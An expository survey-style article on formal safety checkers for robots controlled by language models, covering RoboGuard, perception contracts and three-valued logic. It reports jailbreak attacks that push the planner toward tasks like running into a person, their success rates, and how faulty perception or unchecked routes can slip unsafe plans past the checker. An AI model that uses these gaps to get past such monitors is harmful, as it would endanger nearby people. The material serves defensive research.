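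Many checkers express the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. "Always p" means that p is true at every step, and "eventually p" means that p is true at some step. The pan rule becomes

always not (the robot carries a hot pan and a person is near)

A formula can use "eventually" to express a duty, such as closing the fridge after opening it. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the plan has broken the rule so far. The software then feeds the plan to the automaton one action at a time. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes such formal rules as among the most rigorous defences for these robots.

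### From the safety chip to RoboGuard

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, a "safety chip" for robots controlled by language models. A person writes the constraints in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. A monitor then blocks any action that would break a constraint and sends an explanation of the problem to the planner, which generates a new plan.

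In a simulated household with up to five constraints per task, robots with expert-checked formulas obeyed the constraints in every run. A language model that had the constraints only in its prompt obeyed them in 54 to 62 percent of runs. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints, the rates were 100 percent with the formulas and 34 percent with the prompt alone.

The monitor needs a truth value for each statement about the scene, such as "the fridge is open." Yang and colleagues assume "perfect truth value functions", and in the household tests they read the values directly from the simulator. The tests therefore show that the logic works when those values are correct. Yang and colleagues left the use of neural networks to determine the values to future work.

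Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, removed the need to write separate constraints for each place. The designer of their checker, RoboGuard, supplies only general rules, such as "do not harm others" and "stay away from hazardous areas". RoboGuard then works in four steps:

1. It receives the current scene graph from the robot's mapping software.
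2. A second language model, which never receives the user's prompts, turns the general rules into formulas about this scene. If the graph contains a construction area, for example, the rule about hazardous areas becomes "always not go to the construction area".
3. Software converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it.
4. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

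Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas from step 2, whatever plan the first model proposes. They tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into harmful behaviour. The harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit and running into a person. The most effective attack prepared in advance succeeded 92.3 percent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. Attackers who could inspect RoboGuard's formulas and map succeeded 5.2 percent of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every attack. It allowed every safe task in both settings.

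These tests cover bad plans but not inaccurate maps. In the simulations, the scene graph was in effect the scene, so it could not be wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate world model and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures.

One of the RoboGuard demonstrations shows how this could happen. The robot had orders to find a person and run into them. Its graph contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about people and let the robot explore. When the mapping software detected a person, RoboGuard added a rule that protected them. If the software had missed the person, the robot would have had no such rule to break. The theorem would still have been true, because it covers only the formulas RoboGuard writes.

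### A safe destination with an unsafe route

Even with a correct graph, a checker can accept an unsafe plan if it ignores part of the graph. In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran RoboGuard on 14 plans from a language-model planner. RoboGuard correctly wrote a rule against entering a construction area, but it accepted two plans to visit a laboratory reachable only through that area. Those plans named the destination but not the route. RoboGuard blocked two plans that named the area and accepted five safe ones. It gave no verdict on the other five because it and the planner used different formats for inspection commands.

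GARV fixes this by expanding each action into the regions along the route before checking the plan. If the navigation software might take any of several routes, GARV can check all of them. Das and colleagues caution that a missing edge or an outdated graph can invalidate the result. They also did not model perception errors.

### A contract over facts

When the estimate is a set of facts, a perception contract lists the sets F that perception may report in each true scene s:

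M(s) = { F : every plan that the checker admits on the basis of F is safe in s }

To apply the pan rule, suppose the plan is to carry a pan along a certain route. Perception reports whether the pan is hot and whether a person is near the route, which gives four possible reports. The checker blocks the plan only if the report is "hot pan, person near".

| True scene | Permitted reports |
|---|---|
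| Hot pan, person near | Only "hot pan, person near" |
| Hot pan, nobody near | All four |
| Cool pan, person near | All four |
| Cool pan, nobody near | All four |

If perception misses a person, the checker admits an unsafe plan. A false detection only makes it block a safe plan, which delays dinner. The contract is therefore one-sided and permits false detections but not misses, just as the wall contract permits any underestimate of the distance.

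The same is true of any rule that forbids a combination of facts and never mentions a fact being absent. If the report contains every true fact and some false ones, the false ones can add a forbidden combination but can't remove one. The checker therefore blocks every plan it would block with perfect perception, and possibly others. This allows a simpler, slightly stricter contract, in which the report must include every true fact the rule mentions and may include anything else.

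Reporting a person as a coat stand can be harmful because it misses a person as well as adding a phantom coat stand. Merging two people into one also misses a person, whereas reporting one person as two is harmless under the pan rule. The effect of an error in the graph's edges depends on how the checker uses them. If it tests every path through the graph, an extra edge only adds paths to test. If it tests only the shortest path, an extra edge may lead it to approve a shortcut that does not exist. The robot may then find the shortcut blocked and take a dangerous route that the checker never tested.

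Like any backup, a refusal must itself be safe. For example, a robot already holding a hot pan cannot wait indefinitely for a falsely detected person to leave.

### Rules with no harmless error

An extended rule could forbid both carrying a hot pan when a person is near and leaving a lit stove when nobody is near it.

| True scene | Wrong report | Unsafe plan that the checker admits |
|---|---|---|
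| Person at the stove | Nobody there | Carry the hot pan past the stove |
| Nobody at the stove | Person there | Leave the kitchen with the stove lit |

Either kind of error now lets an unsafe plan through, so the contract permits only the correct report. Adjusting the detector's sensitivity does not solve this, because it usually reduces one kind while increasing the other.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculated this trade-off for a simulated car that must stop if a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead and must not stop otherwise. Engineers often maximise recall, the share of real pedestrians that the software reports. Doing so made the car more likely to stop, whether or not a pedestrian was there. Maximising precision, the share of reported pedestrians that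 are real, made it less likely to stop in both cases. Badithela and colleagues conclude that neither strategy can satisfy all the requirements.

Duties can reverse which false reports are harmless. If the robot must eventually turn off the stove, a false report that the stove is on only sends the robot back to check, but a false report that the stove is off lets the robot finish while the stove is still on.

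A contract that permits no errors is very hard to meet across a whole scene. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot mapped outdoor areas containing a person, a car, a truck and several trees. When its planner used the most likely label for each map cell, every label stayed correct throughout the run in only about 10 percent of the test areas.

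### Letting perception answer "unknown"

Three-valued checking adds the answer "unknown" to "true" and "false". It usually follows the logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) sets out. The values are ordered false < unknown < true. The value of "A and B" is the lower of the values of A and B, and the value of "A or B" is the higher. The checker admits a plan only if the forbidden condition is false, rather than unknown or true.

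Suppose the perception system cannot determine whether a person is near. If the pan is hot, "hot and near" is unknown, so the checker blocks the plan. If the pan is known to be cool, "hot and near" is false, so the plan can go ahead.

This lets perception err harmlessly even under two-sided rules. It can answer "unknown" whenever it is unsure, and only a definite wrong answer breaks the contract. For measured quantities, engineers can build the unknown range into the predicate. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) includes a user-set uncertainty threshold for this purpose. If "near" means within 1 m and the distance error is at most 0.3 m, the software can answer "unknown" for any estimate between 0.7 and 1.3 m, which makes every definite answer correct.

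The scene graph also has to distinguish "nobody is there" from "the robot has not looked". RoboGuard's demonstration treated an empty graph as an empty building. A strict three-valued checker would treat every unseen room as possibly occupied, and might then block the robot from going to look.

If a plan depends on ten facts and each is unknown 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the checker blocks about 40 percent of safe plans. Kleene's logic also causes some unnecessary refusals, because when "near" is unknown it gives "near or not near" the value "unknown", although one of the two must be true. A checker can avoid this by testing the plan separately for each possibility.

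Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, reduce the checking needed by being strict only about actions the robot cannot undo. Their simulated lunar rover follows plans from a language model. It may try a reversible action unless a required fact is known to be false. Before an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a live power unit, every required fact must be known to be true. If some are unknown, the software selects the least demanding measurements that would settle them.

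In 58 simulated runs, the software received 23 proposals for an irreversible action while a required fact was still unknown. The language model made 19 of these in normal operation, and the researchers inserted the other four. The software withheld all 23, and the rover never took a hazardous action. A version that allowed actions despite unknown facts carried out all 21 such proposals in its 36 runs, and eight of the actions were hazardous. In six of those, the rover tried to set cargo down on a stand that was already occupied.

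In 17 of 19 cases, the only measurement needed was a 5.7-second reading of one serial plate. When the strict rule applied to every action, the typical run on nine of the harder missions took 1.5 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times under the mixed rule. In some trials the strict rule also left the rover stuck, because it had to empty its gripper before reading a label but could not put anything down until it knew the space was free.

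The safety proof assumes that every definite measurement is correct. In the simulated runs, 0.72 percent of sensed values were wrong. In separate random trials, hazardous actions first appeared at an error rate of 5 percent, in 2 of 1,000 trials. These results are good evidence for the approach, but the setting suits it because the cargo carries machine-readable labels, the equipment reports its own condition, and there are no people. Huang and colleagues also assume that a reversible action does no harm if a required fact turns out to be false. A household robot that carries a hot pan into someone can drive back but cannot undo the burn, so much of its movement near people would have to count as irreversible.

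Marking a value "unknown" protects the robot only when the perception system detects that the information is missing. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), the control software does not send a robot to a target whose position is missing, and this check blocked the injected perception faults in every run. Without the check, the system dispatched all eight unsafe steps, and six of them moved a robot. A plausible but wrong position would be much harder to catch.

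Sundarsingh and colleagues use sets of labels instead of a single "unknown". For each map cell, conformal calibration produces a set that should contain the true label at a chosen rate. The planner assumes whichever label in the set requires the most distance. If a cell might hold a tree or a person, the robot keeps the 4 m required for a person instead of the 0.5 m required for a tree. With a target of 95 percent, the robot completed 98 percent of its missions safely, compared with 66 percent when it trusted the most likely label, but its average path was about 50 percent longer.

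In new test areas with different numbers of trees and dawn or dusk light, the sets contained every true label in 80 percent of areas, below the 90 percent target. The method also assumes that the sensor gets a reading from every object in view, so it does not cover objects the sensor misses completely.

### Has anyone built such a contract?

Nobody appears to have published a perception contract, with both a correctness proof and a conformance test, for the scene graph of a robot controlled by a language model.

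Separate papers supply parts of what such a checker needs. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed an assumption for TaxiNet that lists the acceptable labels for each true state, but the labels are ranges of two measured numbers. *Pacti* (2023) calculates how often an object detector must report the right class for the whole system to satisfy a temporal-logic formula with a required probability. This is a contract over object labels, but it limits average error rates and does not identify which errors are dangerous in which scene. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) defines its predicates over an uncertain map instead of assuming that the map is right. This helps the planner but does not test the software that builds the map.

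A contract seems feasible for a rule against running into people. It could require the graph to include every person within a certain distance of the robot's route and place them in the correct region within a certain time of their arrival. Engineers could test this in a room with motion-capture cameras.

The time limit would matter a lot. The caregiving robot in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) takes 1.15 seconds to build its scene graph, and it builds the graph only once per skill, such as picking up a piece of food. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time and may cover much more before the skill ends. The robot therefore also runs a simple human detector that takes about 4 milliseconds. In one demonstration, a person approached while the robot was holding a knife, and it moved away and turned the blade aside.

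### What is the true value of "fragile"?

The hardest objection is that no instrument measures whether words such as "fragile" and "hazardous" apply to an object, although engineers can measure the distance to a wall or the temperature of a pan. If nobody can establish which scenes contain a hazard, no test can show whether a report belongs to M(s).

RoboGuard moves this problem into its second language model. The model determines which objects and areas count as hazardous, and the formulas mention only those. The automaton never has to interpret the word, but the result still depends on the model's classifications. Ravichandran and colleagues found that RoboGuard's failures came from missing or inappropriate formulas, sometimes because the meaning was subtle, as in tests that required recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step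 reasoning, the attack success rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. Making its output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7 percent. The hammer is also a problem for perception because its danger depends on what someone intends to do with it, which a picture of the hammer cannot show.

Engineers could use human judgements as the ground truth, asking several people whether each object is fragile and counting it as fragile if any of them says yes. This errs on the safe side for a one-sided rule. It also makes conformance testable, but only against the labellers' judgements. If a glass looks like plastic in the photograph, every labeller may make the same mistake as the network. For a two-sided rule, no way of settling disagreements is safe in both directions.

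A second language model could do the labelling with less effort. *PerceptTwin* (2026) reconstructs the scene and uses a "judge" model to assess a plan's results. The paper assumes that users cannot tamper with the judge or with the model that labels the objects. Such a judge may catch many bad plans, but its verdict is still a model's assessment rather than a measurement.

Narrower predicates work better where engineers can find them. "Hazardous" could become "hotter than 50 °C", "has an exposed blade" or "inside the area marked on the site plan". "Fragile" could become "breaks under a grip force of 20 newtons", which engineers can test on sample objects. Huang and colleagues handle permission in a similar way. Their rover needs a recorded approval from Earth before it removes a module from a live unit, so the software only has to check whether the approval has arrived, not judge whether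 the removal is acceptable.

Predicates narrower than "hazardous", such as "hot", "sharp" and "heavy", make the perception claim testable, but the list of predicates may be incomplete. These three, for example, would miss a bottle of bleach. A list is still an improvement, because people can read, criticise and extend it, whereas they can't inspect how a network classifies objects as "hazardous" in the same way.

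The third reply is to put physical limits beneath the symbolic rules. A robot that grips everything gently needs to know less about what is fragile. A robot that treats every pan as hot only has to detect people, and a geometric safety layer can help by keeping the pan away from anything solid. These limits depend on quantities that engineers can measure, so they are the best protection against burns, cuts and collisions. But they restrict useful work, because a robot that keeps its distance from everyone can't feed a patient or hand over a cup.

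Physical limits of this kind cannot prevent some dangers. A robot could bring someone the wrong medicine slowly, gently and without touching anything on the way. If the bottle has a barcode, a narrower predicate based on it solves the problem. Otherwise, the checker has to rely on a label from the perception system, which engineers can test only against human judgement.
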